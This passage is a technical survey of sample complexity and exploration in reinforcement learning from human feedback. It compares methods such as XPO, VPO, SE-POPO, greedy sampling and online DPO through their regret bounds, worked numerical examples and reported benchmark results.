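SpannerSampling submits two responses per prompt (N = 2), so a comparison oracle can replace the reward oracle by labeling the pair. According to Foster and colleagues' appendix on preference feedback, only the fitting step has to change, from least squares on reward differences to maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantees stay the same except for a factor of exp(R_max) in T_data.

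Most of the algorithm does not need reward values. The first phase chooses pairs by their features alone, and the fit uses only differences in reward, which labels can determine. The tilted policy depends on the size of these differences, not just their order, and large differences take many labels to measure, especially when the comparison response always comes from π_ref.

The same lower bound on draws holds when the learner sees only pairwise labels. In the hard problem used to prove the bound, every reward is exactly 0 or 1, so a learner with the reward oracle could read the rewards of both responses and generate a Bradley–Terry label itself by tossing a suitably weighted coin. If some algorithm could solve the problem from labels with fewer draws than the bound requires, this learner could run it and contradict the theorem.

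A learner that sees reward values and knows the maximum is 1 can also stop searching once a response scores 1. A pairwise label is a coin flip whether the two responses are equally good or equally bad, so a learner that sees only labels can't tell these cases apart until it finds a response that is clearly better or worse.

### The base-model barrier for policy gradients

Developers with an automatic checker often train with policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show how the number of reward queries depends on the base model, their term for π_ref. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of H tokens, each token has k possible values, and the reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 otherwise. The model is linear in its features, with a margin γ separating each correct token from the alternatives.

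Their key quantity is the likelihood quantile Q(ε). For a fraction ε of prompts, the base model produces the correct response with probability at most Q(ε). Their algorithm first tries a draw from the current policy. If that is wrong, it draws up to m more responses from an equal mixture of the base model and uniform guessing, stopping at the first correct one. To reach an expected error of ε, it needs about

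(m + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, where m is the smaller of 1/Q(ε) and k^H.

Suppose the base model succeeds with probability at least 0.01 on 95% of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the rest. For an error of 10%, m is at most 100. For an error of 1%, the learner must also solve most of the hard prompts, so m is k^H, which is 10²⁰ for H = 20 tokens with k = 10 choices for each.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any learner with access to the base model needs on the order of 1/(Q(ε)·γ²) reward queries. A learner limited to one query per prompt needs more, on the order of 1/(Q(ε)·γ²·ε).

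A better pre-training algorithm doesn't remove the barrier. Any pre-training algorithm can end up with Q(ε) no higher than k^(−H) if it has fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already achieves an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning has little left to improve.

These bounds are consistent with SpannerSampling, whose T_data doesn't depend on coverage, because the rewards differ. When rewards are linear in a few features, a bad response's score helps predict the scores of better ones. Here, an answer with one wrong token gets the same 0 as gibberish, so a failed attempt rules out little besides that answer. Using pairwise labels instead would lower the bound by at most a factor of two, because a learner could generate each label from two of these rewards.

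A checker that can verify partial answers does help, because the learner can then find the correct response one token at a time, with about (H·k + 1/ε)/γ² queries. In the example, H·k is 200 instead of 10²⁰. In a synthetic experiment with 32 types of prompt, there were 4 types that the base model had almost no chance of answering correctly. Its average success on these 4 stayed at zero after training with rewards for complete answers, but rose with rewards for partial answers.

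In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned the correct derivation by supervised fine-tuning reached about 85% exact matches after training with sparse rewards. Without the fine-tuning, the model stalled near 10%. Models that initially had zero probability of producing the target behaviour learned nothing.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised most of the likelihood quantiles, but both models had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. This doesn't prove that the models could never solve them, because the estimates used 64 attempts per problem, and a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

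Policy gradients can also be slow when the base model is good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which π_ref takes at most six draws on average to produce a best response, yet REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. This bound is on gradient steps, not reward queries. If the best response has probability 1/6, best-of-26 finds it with probability 0.99.

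The cause is "coverage collapse", in which expected reward rises while the best response becomes less likely. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.98 and 0, and the policy produces them with probabilities 0.17, 0.80 and 0.03. A small gradient step raises the second response's parameter 2.7 times as much as the first's, because the second is much more common. The step therefore increases expected reward but makes the best response less likely. In the paper's construction, the best response's probability becomes exponentially small before it recovers, and the gradient almost vanishes in the meantime.

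A KL penalty towards π_ref doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, but a weak penalty also lets the probability of the best response fall. Huang and colleagues instead reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals and use a strong penalty towards it. Each stage changes the policy only a little, but the improvements accumulate. For softmax policies that are linear in fixed features, they prove that the base model's coverage controls both the number of samples and the number of gradient steps under this scheme.

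## Exploration with pairwise labels alone

A pairwise label only gives information about the difference between two responses, so a learner that finds an unfamiliar response must also choose what to compare it with. Suppose it draws two unfamiliar responses, u and v. Comparing them shows which is better, but not whether either beats the learner's current best response. Comparing u with a very poor response also helps little, because u will probably win whether it is mediocre or excellent.

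Most algorithms in this area choose the first response optimistically, meaning that the learner acts as if the most favourable reward function that still fits the labels were true. The learner earns a high reward if that function is right. Otherwise, new labels should reveal the error, but only if the comparison tests the belief that led the learner to choose the response.

### The optimism term in XPO

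*Exploratory Preference Optimization* introduced XPO, which adds one term to the loss of online DPO. In each round, the learner draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from π_ref, and obtains a label. The next policy is the one that minimizes

α·Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + the DPO loss on all labels so far,

where the sum runs over the responses drawn from π_ref in earlier rounds, and α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism.

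The new term lowers the probability of responses that π_ref produces. To see why this amounts to optimism, recall the rearranged closed form that DPO uses:

β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r*(x,y) − V*(x), where V*(x) = β·log Z(x).

V*(x) is the highest value of J_β that any policy can reach on prompt x. We can also treat any other policy as the optimum for some reward function. If the reward of ỹ stays fixed, a policy that gives ỹ a lower probability implies a higher V. The new term therefore favours policies whose implied rewards make some responses much better than ỹ. The DPO loss limits this optimism to reward differences that the labels don't yet determine.

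Suppose π_ref returns one of only two responses, a common one with probability 0.999 and a rare one with probability 0.001. Let R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. The first round will probably compare the common response with itself, which gives no information. Online DPO then stays at π_ref for about 500 rounds on average, as in the previous section. In XPO, the optimism term instead pushes the reward gap to its maximum of 1, which multiplies the odds of the rare response by exp(20). The second round therefore almost certainly compares the rare response with the common one.

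If the rare response is worse by 1, the labels soon correct the policy. With α = 0.01, the optimism term favours the mistaken policy by about 0.13 per round, but the DPO loss penalizes it by about 0.46 per round on average.

### What XPO guarantees

XPO's theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the KL-regularized optimum, and that β·|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max for any policy in the class. After T rounds, the best of the policies it has produced has regret in J_β of at most order

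(V_max + R_max)·exp(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(|Π|·T/δ)·log²T / T)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

For any distribution μ over responses, the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) has a largest value over all policies in the class and all responses. The coverability of the policy class, C_cov, is the smallest such value that any μ can achieve. In the example with two responses, a μ that gives each a probability of one half keeps the ratio at or below 2, whereas the ratio relative to π_ref can be close to 1,000. XPO's bound thus avoids the exp(R_max/β) factor of passive sampling, because the learner doesn't have to rely on π_ref to produce the rare response.

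The coverability C_cov is at most the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The bound is useful only if the policies in the class are similar enough, or spread their probability widely enough, to keep C_cov much smaller than that number.

The dependence on reward range is a more immediate problem. The number of labels needed for regret ε grows in proportion to exp(4R_max)/ε². The exponential factor is about 55 at R_max = 1 and 485 million at R_max = 5. The paper describes exponential dependence on R_max as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but later work contradicts this claim.

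The choice of ỹ also matters because, according to the paper, drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even when π_ref has good coverage. The guarantee still holds if π_ref is replaced by any fixed policy or by a uniform mixture of all the policies so far.

### Minimizing the XPO objective

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimizer in every round. For linear softmax policies, the DPO loss is convex, but the added log π term is concave in the parameters and can create local minima. The full objective becomes convex when β is large relative to R_max. According to the paper, it should get harder to minimize as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most. Foster and colleagues' worst-case hardness result for proper algorithms also applies to XPO.

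The experiment in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with gradient updates over three iterations, each using a large batch of labels from a preference model. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, here called DPO.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
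| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

A model trained elsewhere on best-versus-worst pairs from eight responses scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. It used four times as many generated responses as XPO. According to the paper, repeating the training with a different random seed can change the chat scores by three to four points, so XPO's advantage of about two points over DPO on those benchmarks could be chance.

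### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached a similar objective from the reward model's side. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + α·J*(r),

where J*(r) is the best value of J_β attainable if r were the true reward. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, it prefers one that promises a high value.

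Labels don't determine the absolute level of r, so a learner could increase the bonus J*(r) without limit by adding a constant to every reward. VPO prevents this by requiring r to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. Substituting the closed form then turns the bonus into a penalty on log π for responses from π_cal. With π_cal = π_ref, this penalty is essentially XPO's optimism term. Reversing its sign gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

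VPO draws both responses from the current policy. When rewards are linear in known features, its cumulative regret in J_β grows as √T, but the bound also contains a factor exponential in R_max/β. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) also obtains √T regret for an optimistic method with linear rewards. With k labelled pairs per round, its bound falls by a factor of √k.

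### When optimism leads to the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the exponential factors aren't just the result of loose analysis. They do this by constructing one problem for VPO and another for methods that always compare with π_ref.

In the first problem, response g has reward 1, while u and v have reward 0. The reference policy returns each of the three with probability 1/3. Suppose the calibration policy always returns g, so VPO measures every reward relative to g.

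1. The first pair contains only u and v with probability 4/9. Its label gives no information about g.
2. The most optimistic reward function then sets g to 0 and gives at least one of u and v the maximum reward R_max, since nothing in the data contradicts this.
3. The next policy returns g with probability at most exp(−R_max/β), so the next pair almost certainly contains only u and v again.

The learner keeps choosing u and v because it is uncertain how they compare with g, but it never compares either of them with g. If R_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 0.16 its regret is at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round ½·exp(R_max/β). At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Cumulative regret grows linearly over this period for any α.

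Drawing the second response from the calibration policy would fix this problem, since every comparison would then include g. XPO does this with the reference policy π_ref as the calibration policy, but Li and Yan's second problem shows how this choice can fail. In that problem, a poor response has reward 0, and two good ones have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. The reference policy returns each good response with probability only 1/κ, and otherwise returns the poor one.

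With R_max = 10, κ = 20,000 and β = 0.1, nearly every comparison is between a good response and the poor one. The better of the two good responses loses about once in 22,000 labels, and the other about once in 3,000. Until one of them loses, the optimistic reward function gives both the maximum score, and the policy returns them equally often. The policy's regret is then about 0.93 per round, because half of its responses have a reward 2 below the best.

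With constant probability, the learner stays in this state until round κ or ½·exp(R_max), whichever comes first. Here that is again about 11,000 rounds. The horizon is exponential in R_max only if κ is too, so the result concerns reference policies that rarely produce good responses. A single comparison between the two good responses would favour the better one 88% of the time.

### SE-POPO and a rising standard of comparison

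Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals and draws the second response from a sampler, π_sam, that stays fixed within each interval. The policy learned in one interval becomes the sampler for the next.

Within an interval, a subroutine called POPO uses a different bonus from XPO and VPO. It rewards a high estimated chance of beating the sampler, rather than a high estimated reward:

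E[σ(β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β·log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)])],

with y drawn from π and y′ from π_sam. This bonus can't exceed 1, so once the model predicts an almost certain win, further optimism adds very little.

POPO bounds preference regret, which is the optimal policy's chance of beating the sampler minus the current policy's chance, summed over T rounds. Labels measure these chances directly, so the bound doesn't require dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. With d features, the bound grows as √(dT), plus a term that vanishes when β is small enough.

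Low preference regret doesn't always mean low regret in reward. Suppose the best response has reward 10 and the policy returns one with reward 9.5. Against a response with reward 9, their chances of winning are 0.73 and 0.62. Against a response with reward 0, both chances exceed 0.9999 and differ by only 0.00003. Chen and colleagues prove that the conversion is safe when y is at most 1 better than y′:

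r*(x,y*) − r*(x,y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)],

where y* is the best response. The exponential factor is gone, but the sampler has to be good enough to keep the reward gap below 1.

The learner can find such a sampler gradually. If the sampler is poor, the best response beats it almost every time, so a policy with low preference regret must also beat it often. With an average preference regret of 0.2, the policy wins about 80% of the time. If the policy returns a single response, its reward is then at least 1.39 higher than the sampler's. Each interval thus raises the sampler's reward by a constant amount, and about R_max intervals are enough.

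To come within ε of the optimal expected reward, SE-POPO needs on the order of

d·R_max⁷·log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε²

labels, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where 𝓡 is the class of reward functions. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while the exp(4R_max) in XPO's label count is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The totals also depend on d and C_cov, which measure different things.

The guarantee assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of a pair, although an appendix extends the results to more general models. The guarantee also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the KL divergence of the optimal policy from π_ref to stay bounded. It therefore applies to training with very weak regularization and doesn't bound regret in J_β at a fixed β.

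### SE-POPO in practice

Computing POPO's bonus requires fresh responses from the policy throughout each optimization, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Reweighting old responses instead gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the part of the bonus that depends on y and kept

E[σ(−β·log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)])].

Simplifying SE-POPO's bonus provably changes it by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee is essentially unchanged when β is small. Like XPO's term, the simplified bonus lowers the probability of responses from the comparison policy. The main practical difference is that SE-POPO keeps updating that policy.

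The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and ran for three iterations. A reward model supplied the labels and judged the first two rows below. A different model judged the last two rows.

| Measure after three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
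| AlpacaEval 2 score | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

Chen and colleagues consider the first two rows more relevant to practice, since the same kind of judge normally provides both training labels and evaluations. SE-POPO's advantage over DPO in those rows is only about one percentage point. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2 is four points, but that is close to the variation between random seeds that the XPO paper reported. SE-POPO's responses were also about 4% longer than DPO's. The bonus may contribute to the extra length, because lowering the probability of sampled responses encourages longer ones.

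A separate test supports the concern about weak comparison policies. Between the second and third iterations, DPO's win rate against the original model rose from 86.8% to 89.4% when the second response came from π_ref, and from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy.

### Comparing each policy with the last one

Li and Yan update the comparison policy every round. They also make it the calibration policy, so that the learner measures optimism relative to the policy it will use in the next comparison:

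1. Draw one response from the previous policy, π_{t−1}, and one from the current policy, π_t, and obtain a label.
2. Choose the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood plus α_t·J*(r), with rewards measured relative to the average under π_t.
3. Set π_{t+1} to the KL-regularized optimum for that reward function.

The policy π_{t+1} favours responses that might be much better than those of π_t, and the next pair to be labelled contains one response from each policy. In the problem with g, u and v, a learner that had settled on u would measure rewards relative to u. With a strong enough bonus, it would try g and compare it with u. VPO almost never makes that comparison.

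Their cumulative regret in J_β is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) times κ^β and a polynomial in R_max and the number of responses. Here κ bounds how strongly π_ref can favour a response over one that people clearly prefer, as in the second problem. At β = 0.1, regret grows as T^0.52, and κ = 20,000 contributes a factor of 2.7. At β = 1, the exponent is 0.67 and the factor is 20,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest at small β, where the earlier methods have the most trouble. Li and Yan conjecture that when β is positive, removing the exponential factors makes regret grow faster than √T.

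The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, each with its own reward. At β = 0, where regret grows as √T, the bound includes the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for free text. Optimizing the objective may also be hard, because the learner has to maximize J*(r), which is convex in r. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also pairs the current policy with the previous one, but adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and allows penalties other than KL.

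### Measuring uncertainty directly

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which computes how uncertain a particular reward gap is, unlike the bonuses in XPO, VPO and SE-POPO. It uses the same kind of novelty measure as SpannerSampling. DEPO takes features from the last layer of a frozen language model and gives a pair a larger bonus if earlier comparisons poorly cover the difference between the two responses' features. The second response in each pair comes from a copy of the policy that the learner refreshes at fixed intervals.

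DEPO's confidence width still contains a factor that is exponential in the reward scale. The analysis also assumes that pairs vary by some minimum amount in every feature direction in every round, which already guarantees much of the coverage that exploration is meant to provide. In the practical objective, the uncertainty only shifts the input of a sigmoid for responses already in the dataset. For a response whose probability hasn't moved from π_ref, a larger shift moves that input to a flatter part of the sigmoid and makes the gradient smaller, so it is unclear whether the practical version directs training towards unfamiliar responses as the theory intends.

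Posterior sampling replaces the bonus with randomness. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) fit a linear reward to the labels, add random noise that is larger in poorly measured directions, and train a policy on the result. Suppose the best-known response has an estimated reward of 0.5 ± 0.1 and an unfamiliar one has 0 ± 1, with independent normal errors. The unfamiliar response then ranks first in about 31% of draws, so the learner tries it regularly without solving an optimistic optimization problem. A second algorithm in the paper reduces the number of labels needed by using experimental design to choose which generated pairs to label. It collects a batch of pairs and greedily selects the most informative ones for annotators, who can label them in parallel. An information criterion that uses only features can't tell good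 responses from bad ones, so it works best when the policy already generates promising candidates.

Their randomized algorithm compares the new policy with the previous one. Its regret counts both responses, so cumulative regret would grow linearly in T if the second response always came from a poor π_ref. The regret bound is of order √(d³T/σ′_min), where σ′_min is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. At R_max = 10, the slope contributes a factor of about 150 to the bound. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) instead samples from a posterior over value functions, and also compares newer policies with older ones. It obtains √T regret on average over the prior.

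### The methods side by side

The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors. XPO's bound is for the best single policy, SE-POPO's is on the number of labels, and the others are on cumulative regret.

| Method | Feedback | Second response | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | One label per round | π_ref or another fixed policy | exp(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log\|Π\|/T), times V_max + R_max | Non-convex objective, with no efficient solver known |
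| VPO | One label per round | Current policy | √T for linear rewards, times a factor exponential in R_max/β | DPO loss plus a similar non-convex term |
| SE-POPO | One label per round | Policy from the previous interval | d·R_max⁷·log\|𝓡\|/ε² labels | Theory assumes exact maximization; the practical version uses a simplified bonus |
| Li and Yan's method | One label per round, single prompt | Previous policy | T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times κ^β and a polynomial in R_max and the number of responses | Exact maximization of a non-concave objective |
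| Randomized rewards (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | One label per round; batches in the experimental-design version | Previous policy | √(d³T/σ′_min) for the version with one label per round | Convex reward fit plus a reinforcement learning solver |
| Posterior over value functions (Feng and Fu) | One label per round | Older policy | √T on average over the prior, times factors for the complexity of the function class | Requires samples from the posterior |

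## When sampling from the current policy is enough

Optimistic methods are hard to run because the learner has to optimize a bonus as well as fit the labels. Several recent results drop the bonus. The learner fits a reward model, takes the KL-regularized optimum for that model as its next policy, and samples from it. The KL penalty itself provides some exploration, because each policy gives nonzero probability to every response that π_ref can produce.

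### Why every candidate stays close to π_ref

For a reward function r with values between 0 and R_max, the KL-regularized optimum π_r satisfies

π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x).

The numerator lies between 1 and exp(R_max/β). Z(x) is the mean of the same exponential over draws from π_ref, so it lies in that range too. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−R_max/β) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

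Although r* is unknown, these limits apply to π* and to every policy the learner might choose. A response that π* returns often will therefore eventually appear in samples from π_ref or any other candidate policy. Without the penalty, one candidate might always return y and another always y′, and samples from the first would provide no information about y′.

| R_max/β | Largest ratio to π_ref | Largest ratio between two candidates | Draws from π_ref to see a response that π* returns half the time |
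|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | at most 5.4 on average |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 | at most 297 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | at most 44,000 |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β, so R_max/β is between 10 and 100 when R_max = 1. The ratios in the table are worst cases, and a real policy may stay much closer to π_ref, but the argument alone guarantees little at these values.

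### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse the simplest algorithm of this kind:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, and obtain a label.
2. Fit r̂ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the KL-regularized optimum for r̂ as the next policy.

"Greedy" means that the learner treats r̂ as the true reward, but the policy still samples at random. Regret in J_β depends only on the first response, so the draws from π_ref add no regret.

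For R_max = 1 and a finite class 𝓡 that contains r*, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, cumulative regret over T rounds is at most

(4/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·d·log(|𝓡|T/δ),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension that may itself grow slowly with T. (The theorem as stated shows a factor of exp(1/β), but the proof arrives at exp(2/β).)

Total regret grows this slowly because, as with SpannerSampling, the KL penalty makes each round's regret roughly proportional to the square of the error in r̂. With the three programs and β = 0.5, a reward model that underrates program c by 0.2 leads to a regret of 0.0049, while one that underrates it by 0.1 leads to a regret of 0.0013, nearly four times smaller. The squared error of r̂ falls roughly as 1/t after t labels, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. If each round's regret were proportional to the error itself, it would fall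 as 1/√t and the total would grow as √T.

As in the best-of-N proofs, the bounded ratio limits how much the squared error of r̂ can grow under a change of measure. The squared error on a different policy's responses is at most exp(2/β) times the squared error on the pairs that the learner drew.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling and optimistic methods had similar regret curves, with greedy sampling slightly worse. For Bradley–Terry labels, the optimistic method added an uncertainty bonus to r̂. For a more general preference model, it drew several candidates from the current policy and used the best as the second response, so best-of-N served as a substitute for optimism that takes little computation. They tried one and three candidates, but using one candidate involves no selection. With only six responses and a penalty as strong as β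 = 1, every method keeps trying all six, so the simulations don't test problems where exploration is difficult.

### What the logarithm hides

The factor in front of the logarithm, (4/β)·exp(2/β + 1), is 80 at β = 1, about 1.2 million at β = 0.2 and 53 billion at β = 0.1. When R_max = 1, regret is at most 2 per round. Even if d and the logarithm were both 1, the bound at β = 0.1 would therefore exceed the maximum possible total regret throughout the first 26 billion rounds.

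Wu and colleagues leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary. The lower bound for passive sampling in the section "Exploration with a reward oracle" suggests that it is, and an example confirms it for this algorithm. Suppose π_ref returns a response with reward 1 with probability exp(−1/β), and otherwise returns one with reward 0. As with online DPO, the policy can stay at π_ref until the response with reward 1 appears.

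The optimal policy returns the rare response about half the time, so each of these rounds adds about 0.69·β to the regret. At β = 0.1, the learner waits 11,000 rounds on average and accumulates a regret of about 760. At β = 0.05, it waits 243 million rounds and accumulates 8.4 million. Regret grows linearly during the wait. The logarithmic bound still holds because its constant is large enough to cover the regret from the wait.

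Other methods can have a much smaller constant. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites an earlier bound for learners with reward feedback that also grows as log T, but its constant is only proportional to 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1.

Greedy sampling may have the better guarantee when the penalty is strong. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves regret bounds for it, under both reward and preference feedback, that are polynomial in log T and don't depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. Bounds for optimistic methods typically grow with that dimension. As β falls and the policy concentrates on fewer responses, sampling from it explores less, and added exploration can give a sharper guarantee.

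### Bounded total regret

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. The same holds for online DPO if each update finds the exact minimizer. But Kang's regret depends only on the response that r̂ ranks highest, while J_β depends on the whole policy. With the three programs at β = 0.5, the optimal policy returns program c 18% of the time. Kang's regret is zero as soon as r̂ ranks c first, even if the policy's probabilities are still wrong. As N grows without limit, best-of-N with r̂ also returns the top-ranked response.

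The theorem assumes that the class of reward functions contains r* and is compact, which roughly means that finitely many functions can approximate all of them. It also assumes that, under every function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin.

A reward function in such a class either picks the right response on almost every prompt or loses at least a fixed amount of reward. Any function that loses this much also predicts labels worse than r* does, by at least some γ₀ in average log-likelihood on pairs from π_ref. The chance that it still fits the data best after t labels falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

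The constant again contains an exponential factor. Because both responses in a pair come from the current policy, γ₀ can shrink by up to a factor of exp(4B/β) under the bounded-ratio argument, where B is the largest absolute reward after shifting rewards to average zero under π_ref. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the shrunken margin. At β = 1, B = 1 and γ₀ = 0.1, the bound is about 280 million times a logarithm. Rare responses also make γ₀ small. If two functions differ only on a response with probability 1/20,000, only about one pair in 10,000 includes that response and can be used to distinguish them.

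The margin condition is restrictive because it applies to every function in the class, not just to r*. Suppose the class contains all linear rewards with bounded weights. If two of them favour different responses, some weights between theirs produce a tie for the best response, which the condition forbids. A class that varies continuously like this can satisfy the condition only if all its functions agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for finite classes and others made of separate pieces.

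Kang's simulation used six responses, 200 rounds and β between 1/3 and 1. The cumulative regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, far sooner than the bound requires. He chose a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.27, but as he notes, the fitted class included a function that ties all the responses. The simulation therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although its result agrees with the theorem's prediction.

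### How coverage improves during training

Neither theorem explains why online training does better than offline training. Wu and colleagues also prove that after n labels on pairs from π_ref, the greedy policy's regret is at most of order (1/β)·exp(2/β)·log(|𝓡|/δ)/n. Summing this bound over T rounds again gives log T, so a learner could get logarithmic regret by labeling only pairs from π_ref. Kang's offline guarantee even has a better constant than his online guarantee.

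Kim and colleagues find an advantage for online training by tracking how coverage changes from round to round in large-batch online DPO. In each round, the learner draws n pairs from the current policy, labels them, and fits a new policy to that batch alone. The DPO loss uses π_ref as its reference in every round. The policies are again linear softmax, here with 1/β absorbed into θ and features of length at most 1.

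Their coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under π* with how much they vary under the sampling policy. Let C(r) be its worst value over all policies whose parameters lie within distance r of the target's. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds exp(2r). If the current policy is within r of the target, then with high probability the next one is within r′, where

(r′)² = A·C(r)/n.

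The quantity A combines the number of features, β, logarithmic terms and a lower bound on how much the features vary under π*. It also includes the factor exp(2·R_max), which comes from the flat part of the sigmoid. Kim and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, so they treat this factor as a constant.

A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Suppose A/n = 0.0001, C(r) = exp(2r), and the starting distance is 5, which corresponds to R_max/β = 10:

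| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 19.5 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 1.09 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0105 | 1.02 | 0.0101 |

After two rounds, coverage is almost perfect and only the batch size limits accuracy. If all the labels came from π_ref, coverage would stay at 22,026 and, by the same formula, it would take over 21,000 batches to reach a distance of 0.0101.

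The batch must be large enough to guarantee an improvement in the first round. With a batch one-twelfth the size, the first round would guarantee only a distance of 5.1, which is no better than the starting distance R. If the batch size exceeds a threshold of order C(R), the theorem guarantees that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a level set by the batch size.

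A tighter proof would not remove the offline disadvantage. Kim and colleagues construct problems in which π_ref nearly always returns one response and the target policy is close to uniform. Few of the n labelled pairs include any other response, so the learner has only about n/C useful labels. For large n, the KL divergence between the target and any policy learned offline is at least of order C/n.

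To reach parameter error ε, an offline learner can need on the order of C/ε² labels. Online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε), ignoring other logarithms. With C = 22,026, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these bounds give 2.2 million labels offline and 86,000 online, ignoring constants.

These rates are compatible with the hardness of passive sampling, because online DPO still needs about C labels in the first batch, which comes from π_ref, and C can be exponential in R_max/β. The hardness results apply before the learner has seen the good responses, and the exponential convergence applies afterwards. Online training needs the extra labels caused by poor coverage almost only once, whereas an offline learner needs more of them for every gain in precision.

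Labels are most valuable at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the learner needs precision. If coverage improves quickly enough as the distance shrinks, the intermediate batches can be much smaller, and the total number of labels is about the size of the first and last batches combined.

In a summarization experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for five rounds on fresh responses labelled by a reward model. The offline version trained for five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the online model kept improving, while the offline one levelled off and partly declined after the first pass. But the online model also received five times as many labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from better coverage and how much from more data.

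### Two rounds with an optimal design

A learner that knows the features of every possible response can avoid poor coverage from the start by using a G-optimal design, which distributes measurements to minimize the largest prediction error over all inputs. For example, if a program's reward is an unknown multiple of the share of tests it passes, the best design draws half its programs from those that pass every test and half from those that pass none. Comparing a program from each group determines the multiple most precisely, unless the reward gap is so large that the labels become unanimous.

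Kim and colleagues adapt this idea to pairwise labels:

1. For each prompt, find the design over responses that best determines rewards relative to their average for that prompt.
2. Use a second design to decide how often to sample each prompt.
3. Draw half of the first batch from this combined design and half from π_ref, and fit a policy with DPO.
4. Draw half of the second batch from the same design and half from the new policy, and fit again.

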